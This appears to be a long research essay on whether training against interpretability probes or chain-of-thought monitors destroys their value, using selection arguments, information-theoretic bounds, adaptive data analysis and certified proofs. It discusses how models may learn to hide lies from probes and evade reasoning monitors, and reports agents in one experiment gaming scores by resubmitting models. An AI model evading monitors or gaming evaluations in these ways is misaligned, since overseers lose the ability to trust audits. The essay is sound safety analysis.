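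If developers discard the models that fail and start afresh, they apply only the mildest form of selection, and a clean result keeps its full evidential value. But that is enough only if the training method produces sound models often enough. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, arguing that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us doesn't enable us to build a stronger one that isn't. Suppose that 99% of the models a method produces are flawed, and that the audit has the same error rates as in the first section's example. The developer would need about nine attempts on average to get a clean result, and the model that passed would still have a 91% chance of being flawed.

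Sensible developers would change the method after the second or third failure. They would then be retraining until the model tested clean, so the repair share would matter again. Hubinger adds that a second attempt helps with ordinary failures only if the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

The 2019 position still allows training on interpretability. Hubinger lists four uses of the tools in Olah's order of importance. Auditing is first, deliberate model design is second, and feedback to the model through a loss penalty or reward is third. Olah and his co-authors had proposed such feedback in an earlier article to train models to make the right decisions for the right reasons, but warned that "this may lead to the model fooling us".

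*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes, as a compromise, that a company may train on interpretability if it keeps the version from before that training, runs its evaluations on that version, and trusts the newer one no more than the older. The company must also make the older version as available as the newer one. This keeps direct training pressure off the audit. But an audit of the older version can't reveal flaws that arose later, and by the post's own natural-selection argument, continued training for capability keeps creating new ones. The compromise therefore works best when training on the signal comes last and is brief.

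### Keeping a signal out of training

Companies have applied the rule mainly to the chain of thought, which is easier to read than activations. Mowshowitz based his argument on a March 2025 paper in which OpenAI argued that models learn to obscure their reasoning when developers optimise against their chain of thought.

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as initial best practices that should eventually form part of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that the automated graders that score a model's work during training shouldn't be able to see its step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to prevent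 models from learning to evade people who monitor that reasoning. Graders should still penalise models that exploit their test environments. This is close to Mowshowitz's division, in which outputs can be trained on and reasoning is kept for inspection.

A company can accidentally expose a signal to training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI examined whether this had made the models harder to monitor and presented evidence that it had not. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. If it is right, at least some training pressure does not noticeably harm monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that signals are lost "rapidly". However, a grader that happens to see the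 reasoning while scoring a task puts much less pressure on it than a penalty aimed at incriminating thoughts.

Shielding a signal from direct training also leaves it under indirect pressure. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers changes the reasoning and the activations too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a worry among researchers that monitorability may be fragile to changes in training procedure and data, and even to continued scaling. A signal that nobody has trained on can therefore still lose its value, so it makes sense to measure it regularly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

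### A direction without a rate

Yudkowsky's sentence makes a weaker claim than people often take from it. He writes that optimising against a detector produces partly better thoughts and partly better-hidden ones, but in that sentence he doesn't specify how much of each. Mowshowitz does make a claim about speed, using the word "rapidly", but he gives no number and doesn't relate the speed to any amount of training.

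A case that Byrnes raises in a footnote shows how much the missing number matters. A system has two available plans for deceiving people, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. No gradient creates the second plan from nothing, but if it ever occurs by chance and earns reward, reinforcement learning makes it more frequent.

To put invented figures on this, suppose a model answers awkward questions honestly 70% of the time, tells lies that a probe detects 29% of the time, and tells lies that the probe misses 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on the probe soon eliminates the detected lies. What happens next depends on how well undetected lies pay compared with honest answers. In a simple model of the process, the odds of an undetected lie against an honest answer after *n* further updates are

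$$\frac{p_n}{q_n}=\frac{p_0}{q_0}\,k^{\,n},$$

where *p* and *q* are the two frequencies, and *k* is above 1 if the lies earn more reward than honesty and below 1 if they earn less.

If undetected lies and honest answers earn equal reward, *k* = 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 70. The model now lies in 1.4% of its answers, down from 30%, so the training has worked very well. If undetected lies earn slightly more, with *k* = 1.1, they make up about 9% of answers after 20 updates. After 36 updates the model lies more often than it did at the start, and after 45 it lies more often than it tells the truth. The probe detects none of these lies. If hiding a lie loses more reward than the lie gains, *k* is below 1 and the lies gradually disappear.

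All of these outcomes fit Yudkowsky's description, although in some of them the developer was right to train on the probe. In the example, if undetected lies start at one in a million answers instead of one in a hundred, they overtake honest answers after 142 updates instead of 45, so making them 10,000 times rarer only about triples the time. Keeping the starting rate at one in a hundred but reducing *k* from 1.1 to 1.01 delays that point to about 430 updates. A richer signal might therefore help more by making the remaining gaps less rewarding to exploit than by leaving fewer of them. Real training is more complicated, and Byrnes points out that a plan that only partly evades the alarm may earn some reward and become a step towards one that evades it completely.

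Neither Yudkowsky nor Mowshowitz distinguishes between kinds of signal. Yudkowsky writes of "a detector", and Mowshowitz's rule covers any technique for analysing how a model reaches its output, so it would apply equally to a probe that gives one number per token and to a full mechanistic account. Byrnes's exception for tools that a model cannot evade implies that quality matters at the extreme, and it probably makes some difference below that too.

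People who agree that training against a signal weakens it also disagree about which form of pressure does the most damage. One commenter under Nanda's post guessed that putting a probe's score in the reward is worse than training on a gradient through the probe, because the gradient will most likely defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning may teach the model to evade many. Nanda was more concerned about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, which he thought would eventually produce models that no probe can read. Refitting also made harmfulness fall in the probe experiment described earlier.

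Part of this disagreement is about what counts as losing a signal. Another commenter separated three outcomes of training on a probe: the model improves without moving its representations, it moves them but a new probe can still find them, or it moves them so that new probes fail as well. In the second case, the developer can no longer trust a clean result from the old probe and has to fit a new one. In the third, the developer can no longer use probes to audit the model for what the old probe detected. Mowshowitz's prohibition doesn't distinguish between these two losses, but a developer deciding whether to train on a signal would need to know how likely each one is.

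## The view that the loss can be counted in bits

Information theory offers one way to supply the missing rate. If we can count both selection pressure and knowledge of the audit in bits, we can estimate how much of either a signal withstands before a clean result becomes weak evidence.

The bandwidth of a signal can mean its demand, which is how much a flawed model must do to pass, or its leakage, which is how much each result reveals to the developer or training algorithm doing the optimising. High demand helps a signal keep its value, while high leakage makes the signal easier to optimise against. A richer signal often has more of both.

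*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with an example. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and both test people by asking them to translate the same sentence. Alice stops strangers on the street, and the first person who can translate the sentence does speak French. Bob's test is just as demanding, but he announces it on a poster one corner earlier, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

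### How much a signal demands

Suppose a flawed candidate passes an audit by luck 10% of the time. Passing then takes log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of selection, and a developer who keeps drawing independent candidates needs about ten tries. In general, getting a flawed model past an audit with sensitivity *s* takes −log₂(1 − *s*) bits of selection, which is 1.3 bits at 60% sensitivity and 6.6 bits at 99%.

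An audit with a high demand can still provide little evidence, because sound models may pass it just as rarely as flawed ones. If 1% of flawed models and 2% of sound ones pass, the demand on a flawed model is 6.6 bits, but a clean result only doubles the odds that the model is sound, which is one bit of evidence. In the first section's example, 10% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones pass, so a clean result provides log₂(0.95/0.10), or 3.2, bits of evidence, close to the demand of 3.3 bits.

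A richer signal can take much more selection to defeat. Suppose an auditor checks twenty edges of a circuit explanation, and a flawed model has an even chance of passing each check. If the checks err independently, finding a flawed model that passes all twenty takes 20 bits of selection, or about a million tries. If all twenty edges carry the same information, it takes only one bit.

Developers who choose the cleanest of *n* finished models apply slightly less pressure than log₂ *n* bits. To see how much less, let *u* again be a model's quantile when all possible models are ranked by their readings. For a random model *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while for the best of *n* it has the density *nu*^(*n*−1), the weight in Gui and colleagues' formula. The KL divergence between these two distributions is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

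$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The term −1/*n* is the average of ln *u* for a winner. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For *n* = 100 the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, or 5.2 bits, compared with a ceiling of 6.6 bits. The gap arises because the best of 100 models falls outside the top 1% of all possible models 37% of the time.

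*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a realistic value for *n*. In this experiment, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten flaws in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. They produced 1,601 methods, and the best result for a flaw was typically chosen from about 150 scored methods. Choosing one of 150 applies at most 7.2 bits of selection, and the formula gives 5.8. The experiment scored methods on tests of behaviour rather than on an interpretability signal, but a company that automated its repairs could put a similar number of candidates through an audit.

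If it takes 20 bits of selection to defeat a signal, choosing among even 150 candidates falls far short. Each additional bit doubles the number of models a developer has to train, so blind selection can defeat a weak signal but is unlikely to defeat a strong one. To get a flawed model past a strong signal, an optimiser needs information about that signal.

### How much each result reveals

Suppose a developer retrains a model for up to twenty rounds, learns only whether it passed or failed the audit after each round, and stops at the first pass. There are only 21 possible audit histories, one for a first pass in each round and one for no pass at all, so the history reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of count for SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions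 about secret test data and stops once it has given the rarer answer a set number of times.

The number is small because the developer can predict nearly all of the history. They could have written down all twenty training recipes before the first audit by assuming that every audit would fail. If they instead train twenty variants and see all twenty verdicts, 2²⁰ histories are possible and the leakage can reach 20 bits.

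Most developers will want to know why a model failed. Suppose the auditor answers by reporting which ten features in a dictionary of 1,000 sparse features were most active on the test prompts. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from 1,000, so each report can reveal up to 78 bits, and twenty reports can reveal up to about 1,560. Including how strongly each feature was active would raise these figures.

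A gradient through a linear probe can reveal more than that in one step, because it contains the probe's weight vector *w*. If *w* has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, one gradient can reveal up to 65,536 bits. A developer who heard only "pass" or "fail" would need at least 65,536 audits to learn as much. But one gradient fully determines the probe's direction, so later steps reveal nothing new about it unless somebody refits the probe.

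Bit counts are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. If each score carries 8 bits, a run with 100,000 scored responses could reveal 800,000 bits, far more than the probe contains. The algorithm probably extracts only a small part of this, because it gets no information about which activations produced a given score. The number of bits a channel can carry is only an upper limit on what an optimiser learns from it.

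An auditor could combine high demand with low leakage by examining a model in great detail and reporting only whether it passed. But a developer who learns only that the model failed must retrain it without knowing what the auditor found, which may lower the repair share.

Chen and colleagues found a hint of this drawback in their runs on sycophancy. Their agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score when they shared results in a forum, as they normally did, and 17.1% when the researchers removed the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be chance.

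### How leaked bits inflate a reading

Statisticians have the same problem when they reuse a data set and let early results guide later analyses, a practice called adaptive data analysis. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews research on this problem and its central result, that limiting the information earlier analyses reveal about the data also limits the bias in later ones.

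*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) expresses this as a formula. For an audit, let φᵢ be candidate *i*'s reading on the prompts the auditor happened to draw, and μᵢ its average reading over many fresh draws. The developer looks at the readings and chooses candidate *T*. The selection bias is the average of φ_T − μ_T, which is how much chance inflates the chosen model's reading.

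Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much the choice *T* reveals about the readings. Russo and Zou's bound requires that the errors φᵢ − μᵢ have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For heavy-tailed errors, *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) replaces mutual information with other measures.

Mutual information equals the average divergence between the distribution of all the readings once we know who won and their distribution before. Looking only at the winner's own reading discards information, so

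$$I\;\ge\;\sum_i P(T=i)\,D_i,$$

where *D*ᵢ is the divergence between the distribution of φᵢ when candidate *i* wins and its ordinary distribution.

Next, a distribution can't shift its average without some divergence. Let Δᵢ be the average amount by which φᵢ exceeds μᵢ when candidate *i* wins. A standard inequality about KL divergence, combined with the assumption about tails, gives for every number λ

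$$D_i\;\ge\;\lambda\Delta_i-\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is largest at λ = Δᵢ/σ², where the inequality becomes

$$D_i\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Finally, average this over the possible winners. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so *I* is at least the squared selection bias divided by 2σ². Rearranging gives

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi_T-\mu_T]\,\right|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

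with *I* in nats. With *b* bits, the limit is about 1.18σ√*b*, so four times the leakage allows only twice the bias.

If 100 candidates are equally good and the developer picks the one with the best reading, *I* = ln 100 and the bound is 3.03σ. The true bias for normally distributed errors is about 2.51σ, so the bound is fairly tight in this case.

The table applies the bound to an audit that measures the share of 2,000 random test prompts on which a model triggers a warning. For a share, σ is at most 0.5/√2000, or about 1.1 percentage points. The leakage figures assume the worst case, in which everything the developer sees is about which prompts happened to be drawn.

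| What the developer sees over twenty rounds | Leakage, at most | Selection bias, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 4.4 bits | 2.8 points |
| Pass or fail for all twenty | 20 bits | 5.9 points |
| The share, to the nearest point | 133 bits | 15 points |
| Ten features out of 1,000 | 1,560 bits | 52 points |

Twenty rounds of simple verdicts therefore can't bias the audit results much in a model's favor. If each round returns a full report, the bound is too loose to be much use, although the actual bias may be far smaller than it allows.

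Russo and Zou describe two reasons why the bias is often smaller than the length of the report suggests. First, only information about the noise counts, and a developer may learn a lot about a model that is unrelated to the noise. If the auditor takes the detailed report from one set of prompts and the final reading from another, independent set, *I* is zero however long the report is. Second, the bias is small when one candidate is clearly the best, because noise then has little effect on which one is selected. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, one of which was truly better, and the bias shrank as that candidate's lead grew.

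Some agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment deliberately relied on luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had submitted the same model again, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting a model does not change its true value, so any gain is selection bias. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its flaw, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

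The bound covers only the average bias, so it is not enough for someone worried about rare disasters. A later revision of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that Russo and Zou's technique doesn't yield guarantees that hold with high probability. According to a formula from Dwork and colleagues, 4.4 bits of mutual information could in principle raise the chance of a one-in-a-million error to 11%.

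Counting the histories that the developer might see gives a stronger guarantee. If an error has probability at most β for every history, and 21 histories are possible, its overall probability is at most 21β. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its share of warnings measured on 2,000 prompts is off by more than five percentage points is at most about 1 in 11,000. Retraining until clean for up to twenty rounds allows 21 histories, which raises the limit to 0.2%. Every further bit of leakage doubles this limit, and about 140 additional prompts halve it. An auditor can therefore offset a few dozen bits with a larger test set, but offsetting 65,536 bits would take about nine million prompts.

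### Reusing secret test data

The same theory suggests how an auditor can answer many questions while revealing little. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a reusable holdout, for this purpose. When an analyst asks for the average of some quantity, Thresholdout checks whether the average on the analyst's own data roughly matches the average on a secret holdout set. If it does, Thresholdout returns the average from the analyst's own data, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly match. If it doesn't, Thresholdout returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. It stops answering once the budget is gone.

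A developer could work this way with an outside auditor, measuring models on the developer's own prompts and learning about the auditor's secret prompts only when results on the two sets disagree. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set if the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size.

They also ran a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst selected the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy measured on the same holdout set was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still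 found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

Adding noise to every answer can also limit the error. In Russo and Zou's model, the error after *k* adaptive questions can grow as √*k* when the answers are exact, but only as the fourth root of *k* when the noise is well chosen. Ignoring constants, the growth after 10,000 questions is a factor of 10 with noise instead of 100 without it.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solved a similar problem for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many classifiers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It also rounds each score to a multiple of the margin, which removes small fluctuations that a participant could exploit.

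Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.1 a participant can improve only about ten times, however often they submit. A list of when those improvements occurred and what the new scores were describes the whole history. By Blum and Hardt's count, that list takes at most about 183 bits for 1,000 submissions, whereas publishing every score to the nearest tenth could reveal almost 3,500 bits. The Ladder's worst-case error therefore grows only with the cube root of log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's error by 1.26 and the ordinary leaderboard's by 10.

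An auditor who adopted this rule would report a new reading only when a model had clearly improved. The developer could still try any number of repairs, but would no longer get credit for changing the reading by a fraction of a point. The protection weakens if several teams query the same audit and share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when one participant has several accounts, the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

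It isn't clear how often developers would need such precautions. Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition and found that the ordinary leaderboard had overfitted very little. The differences between the two leaderboards weren't statistically significant. But when the researchers deliberately attacked both, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate and the Ladder did not. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* grants that developers can overfit to validation data, but says this is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

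Chen and colleagues' results support this. After each attempt, their agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks. If the evaluator had rounded these to the nearest percentage point, 150 attempts could have revealed between 3,000 and 5,000 bits. The top-ranked method still beat the untrained model for all ten flaws on a further, held-out benchmark whose results the agents never saw, so any information the scores leaked did not prevent real improvement.

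### Chance error and blind spots

All these guarantees concern the difference between a reading and the average reading on fresh data. An audit's total error has a second part:

$$\text{reading}-\text{safety}=(\varphi-\mu)+(\mu-\text{safety}).$$

Adaptive data analysis limits the first bracket. The second contains the tool's systematic blind spots, which fresh prompts don't correct. If a probe never responds to lies of omission, a model that deceives only by omission would still pass on a reusable holdout of any size. This seriously weakens the case for counting bits, because the flaws people fear most are those a tool consistently misses.

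The experiment on automated repairs gives another example. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. If they had found a change that suited that benchmark and little else, more examples from it would probably not have helped much.

Counting can still say something about blind spots if they vary unpredictably from one tool to another. Suppose an auditor fits a new probe on randomly chosen examples and keeps it secret, and any flawed model that the developer might train has a chance of at most 2^(−*D*) of passing, where *D* is the demand in bits. If the developer then learns at most *k* bits about the probe, at most 2^*k* histories are possible. Each leads to one final model, once we fix the random choices made in training. Dwork and colleagues' argument then gives

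$$P(\text{a flawed final model passes})\;\le\;2^{\,k-D}.$$

With a demand of 20 bits, twenty rounds of retraining until the audit is clean leave a chance of at most 21 in 1,048,576, or 0.002%. If the leakage reaches 20 bits, that limit rises to 1 and no longer guarantees anything. With a demand of only 3.3 bits, twenty rounds of simple verdicts are enough to lose the guarantee.

This formula joins demand and leakage, but it relies on the strong assumption that the chance of passing comes from something the developer can't predict. If every linear probe has the same weakness, a model that happens to exploit it passes all of them, and the demand on that model is zero bits. Secrecy and fresh probes protect only against errors that differ between probes. Nobody can measure *D* by counting features or edges, because it depends on how the tool responds to flawed models that the auditor has never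 seen.

The formula also doesn't measure how much harm a model can do once it has passed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised the related question of how much optimisation a single observed bit can make possible. In his set-up, someone chooses an action to steer an outcome towards a randomly chosen goal, and the amount of optimisation is the number of bits the outcome reveals about the goal.

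In a simple case, the outcome is 0 if the action matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. Nobody can influence the outcome without seeing the bit, and seeing it gives complete control, so observing one bit allows one bit of optimisation. Wentworth conjectured that observing *n* more bits allows at most *n* more bits of optimisation.

The conjecture is false. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits but opens only for someone who enters a random 50-bit password. Someone who has to guess gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while someone who knows the password gets a million bits through, so observing 50 bits has unlocked a million. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a post on Wentworth's question, says that a single bit can unlock "arbitrarily many", but only if the world is already set up to allow it.

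An audit with a fixed weakness may be set up this way. Suppose a tool reads either the middle layers of a model or the late ones, and the optimiser learns which. By the formula, that one bit can at most double a flawed model's chance of passing, perhaps from 50% to 100%. But it also identifies the half of the layers that the tool doesn't read, and the computation in those layers may be large enough to contain any flaw. The amount of leakage limits how much easier it becomes to find a gap in the audit, but the size of the gap depends on how much of the model the tool leaves unexamined.

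## The view that full mechanistic understanding cannot be gamed

If selection succeeds by finding what a tool leaves unexamined, a tool that leaves nothing unexamined should be safe to select on. This is the argument for a full mechanistic account, and it has four premises:

1. The account covers all the computation that matters to the output.
2. The account is true of the model.
3. The auditor derives it afresh from the new weights whenever the model changes.
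4. The auditor recognises a danger when the account shows one.

If the first three hold, the account depends only on the computation, so only a change in the computation can change the verdict. If the fourth also holds, the verdict can go from dangerous to clean only if the danger is gone, so the repair share is 1. The shift along one direction that gets a model past a linear probe wouldn't make this verdict clean, because a full account would describe both the shift and the later layers that still use the information.

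This reasoning underlies the exception that Byrnes makes, and calls a long shot, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. In a reply to a commenter, he says the interpretability tool could be anything from a linear probe to a team of researchers who stop the model at every step, study its activations for a week and give a score from 0 to 10. Careful scrutiny alone therefore doesn't qualify for the exception, because training can still move the flaw to somewhere the team overlooks.

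Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) orders eight levels of interpretability by difficulty. It calls a tool robust to training if the tool keeps giving correct answers when developers train directly on its output. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer penalises that reading. If the tool is robust, the model can't go on caring about gold coins without the tool showing it. Hubinger also separates questions about one part of a model, such as what a particular attention head does, from questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain mechanism anywhere, and safety mostly depends on the second kind.

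Hubinger wrote in 2022 that progress on robustness to training was "essentially nonexistent", even for questions about single parts of a model. For questions about whole models, he distinguished gradient descent, which takes simple local steps that people might learn to follow, from a model that understands its training and tries to manipulate it. He expected gradient descent to be the easier adversary, though it has direct access to the model's internals and far more computing power than the model uses when it runs. He would start to think that solving alignment was within reach if a tool were robust to gradient descent alone.

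### Where the premises can fail

Existing tools most clearly fail to meet the coverage premise, since even a good dictionary of sparse features leaves part of each activation unexplained. The premise allows an unexplained remainder if the auditor can bound its effect on the output. The auditor must recompute that bound after retraining, because a remainder that was harmless noise in one model may contain the flaw in the next.

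A description can cover every component of a network and still be wrong about some of them. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The argument that full understanding cannot be gamed holds only if the tests are conclusive, but researchers usually test a description on a sample of inputs.

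Whether the third premise holds depends mainly on how much work the analysis takes. A team that needs six months to understand a model and a day to retrain it will be tempted to reuse its old labels and diagrams, even though they describe the model as it was before retraining. Hubinger suggests following the training process. An auditor who knows why gradient descent changed a parameter can tell whether the change made the model more transparent or exploited a flaw in the interpretability tool.

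Dangerous computation becomes harder to recognise as an explanation covers more of the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, expects that people may find a complete explanation as incomprehensible as the network itself. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an algorithm therefore uses the explanation to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic. Another AI system classifies what counts as catastrophic, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than this detector could find ways to fool it. Even then, only a change in the model's computation can change the verdict, but that change may replace a danger the detector catches with one it misses.

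### Every input or some inputs

Suppose an auditor has an account *A* of a model *M*, and both produce a number for each input *x*. A full account comes with a guarantee of the form

$$|M(x)-A(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

If outputs above 1 are dangerous and *A* never exceeds 1 − δ, then *M* never exceeds 1. This holds however *M* was produced, even if a developer trained a million models or passed gradients through the audit.

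If the auditor has checked the inequality only on a set of test inputs, any other model that gives the same outputs on those inputs also passes, whatever it does elsewhere. If *M* misbehaves on one input in a million and *A* omits it, a check on 10,000 random inputs will find no discrepancy 99% of the time. The auditor would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of finding one. Retraining against the tests makes this worse, because it removes only the misbehaviour they find. Some triggers would never turn up in a random sample. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

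A summary checked on only some inputs therefore has the same weakness as a behavioural test, even if it describes the model's internals in great detail. It may be very useful for finding flaws, but it doesn't support the claim that the audit cannot be gamed.

### Sound checks

An audit that guarantees a property for every input is sound, meaning that no model without the property can pass, though some models with it may fail. In the earlier counting argument, the chance of a false pass is therefore zero for every audit history, however many there are. It stays zero even if the developer knows everything about the check and uses it as often as they like.

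Researchers have trained image classifiers against sound checks for years. Image changes too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier change its answer. Certified robustness training produces classifiers with a proof that, for a given image, no change up to a stated size will change the answer. The simplest method replaces every number in the network with an interval and works out the interval of possible outputs.

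Suppose part of a network computes *y* = 2*a* − *b*, and the permitted changes to the image let *a* range from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.4. The lowest possible value of *y* combines the smallest *a* with the largest *b*, and the highest does the reverse:

$$2(0.4)-0.4=0.4,\qquad 2(0.6)-0.2=1.0.$$

So *y* lies between 0.4 and 1.0. If the network answers "cat" whenever *y* is positive, it will answer "cat" for every permitted version of the image. The developer can include the lower bound in the training loss and use gradients to raise the bound. If training reduces the weight on *b* from 1 to 0.5, the bound rises to 0.6, and so does the true worst case. Training can't raise the bound while leaving *y* below it for some permitted version of the image.

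In deeper networks the intervals are usually wider than necessary. Suppose the next layer computes *z* = *y* − 2*a*. This equals −*b*, so it lies between −0.4 and −0.2 and is always negative. Interval arithmetic treats *y* and *a* as independent and gives a range from −0.8 to 0.2. The check can't confirm that *z* is negative, so it would reject a network that has the desired property.

Training exploits this looseness but does not produce a false certificate. Suppose a network has a true worst case of 0.5 and a lower bound of −0.1, so the check rejects it. Training on the bound might produce a network with a true worst case of 0.3 and a bound of 0.2, which passes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because training made the true worst case worse by favouring a network that is easier to check. The certificate is still valid, so the clean result is not misleading.

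Training networks to be certifiable greatly reduces their accuracy. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind trained classifiers with interval bounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. When each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, their network classified about 49% of the test photographs correctly and had a certificate for about 32%. Ordinary networks classify over 95% correctly. By 2024, the best methods had reached only about 53% correct and 35% certified. For changes of up to 2 steps, results improved more, from about 70% correct and 50% certified to about 80% and 63%.

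Certified training is a clear exception to the rule that optimising against a check destroys it. It has passed gradients directly through the bounds for years, and the certificates remain valid, barring software and rounding errors. But they guarantee only a very simple property, that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer, which may still be wrong.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to connect sound checks with mechanistic understanding. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

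The networks all solved the task in much the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to into the output. This description is good but not exact, because the copying step doesn't reliably favour the right output for roughly the seven smallest numbers. The flaw matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. Someone who checked the description on 1,000 random sequences would probably not find it.

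Gross and colleagues turned such descriptions into proofs. Each proof has a calculation *C* that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for every network of this design,

$$C(M)\le \text{the true accuracy of }M.$$

The argument covers every network, so it applies however a developer arrived at a particular one. To audit a retrained network, the developer would rerun the calculation on the new weights, as the third premise requires.

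The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Because of this structure, a network that is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the full sequence. The proof therefore has to check only the simpler ones. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations based on the mechanism, and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

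| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Approximate two of the parts more coarsely | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more, though understanding the network recovers some of the loss. The 70.2% proof would guarantee only 34.9% if it added the worst cases of two components separately, because the same number in the sequence could then take two different values at once, like *a* in the interval example. Separating out the part that depends on only one of the variables avoids most of this error. Gross and colleagues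 also found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter when the approximation was closer to what the network did.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as one in which an auditor gives a verifier program the model's weights and an explanation from any source, and the program returns a guaranteed bound. A wrong explanation makes the bound weak but not false, so the auditor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the explanation, even if that was the developer or another AI system.

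The main obstacle is noise. Suppose a network has 100 small terms that nobody understands, each of which moves a score up or down by 0.01, and the answer changes if together they move it by 0.5 in the wrong direction. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1, and the chance that it reaches 0.5 in that direction is about 1 in 3.5 million. But in the worst case all 100 terms agree and the total is 1.0, so a proof that the answer stays the same has to show that enough of the terms cancel. Gross and colleagues met this problem in a single attention head. When they approximated three of its matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't reach the worst case.

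### Explanations that assume no conspiracy

ARC funded this work but thinks that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a lack of structure is generally hard to prove. For example, everyone expects zeros to make up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, because nothing is known that would make the digits favour one value, but nobody has proved it. ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way, using heuristic explanations. These assume that the parts of a network are unrelated except where somebody has pointed out a relationship, and give a best guess that further discoveries can overturn. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

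An explanation that isn't a proof needs another standard of completeness. ARC's is surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities in bits:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

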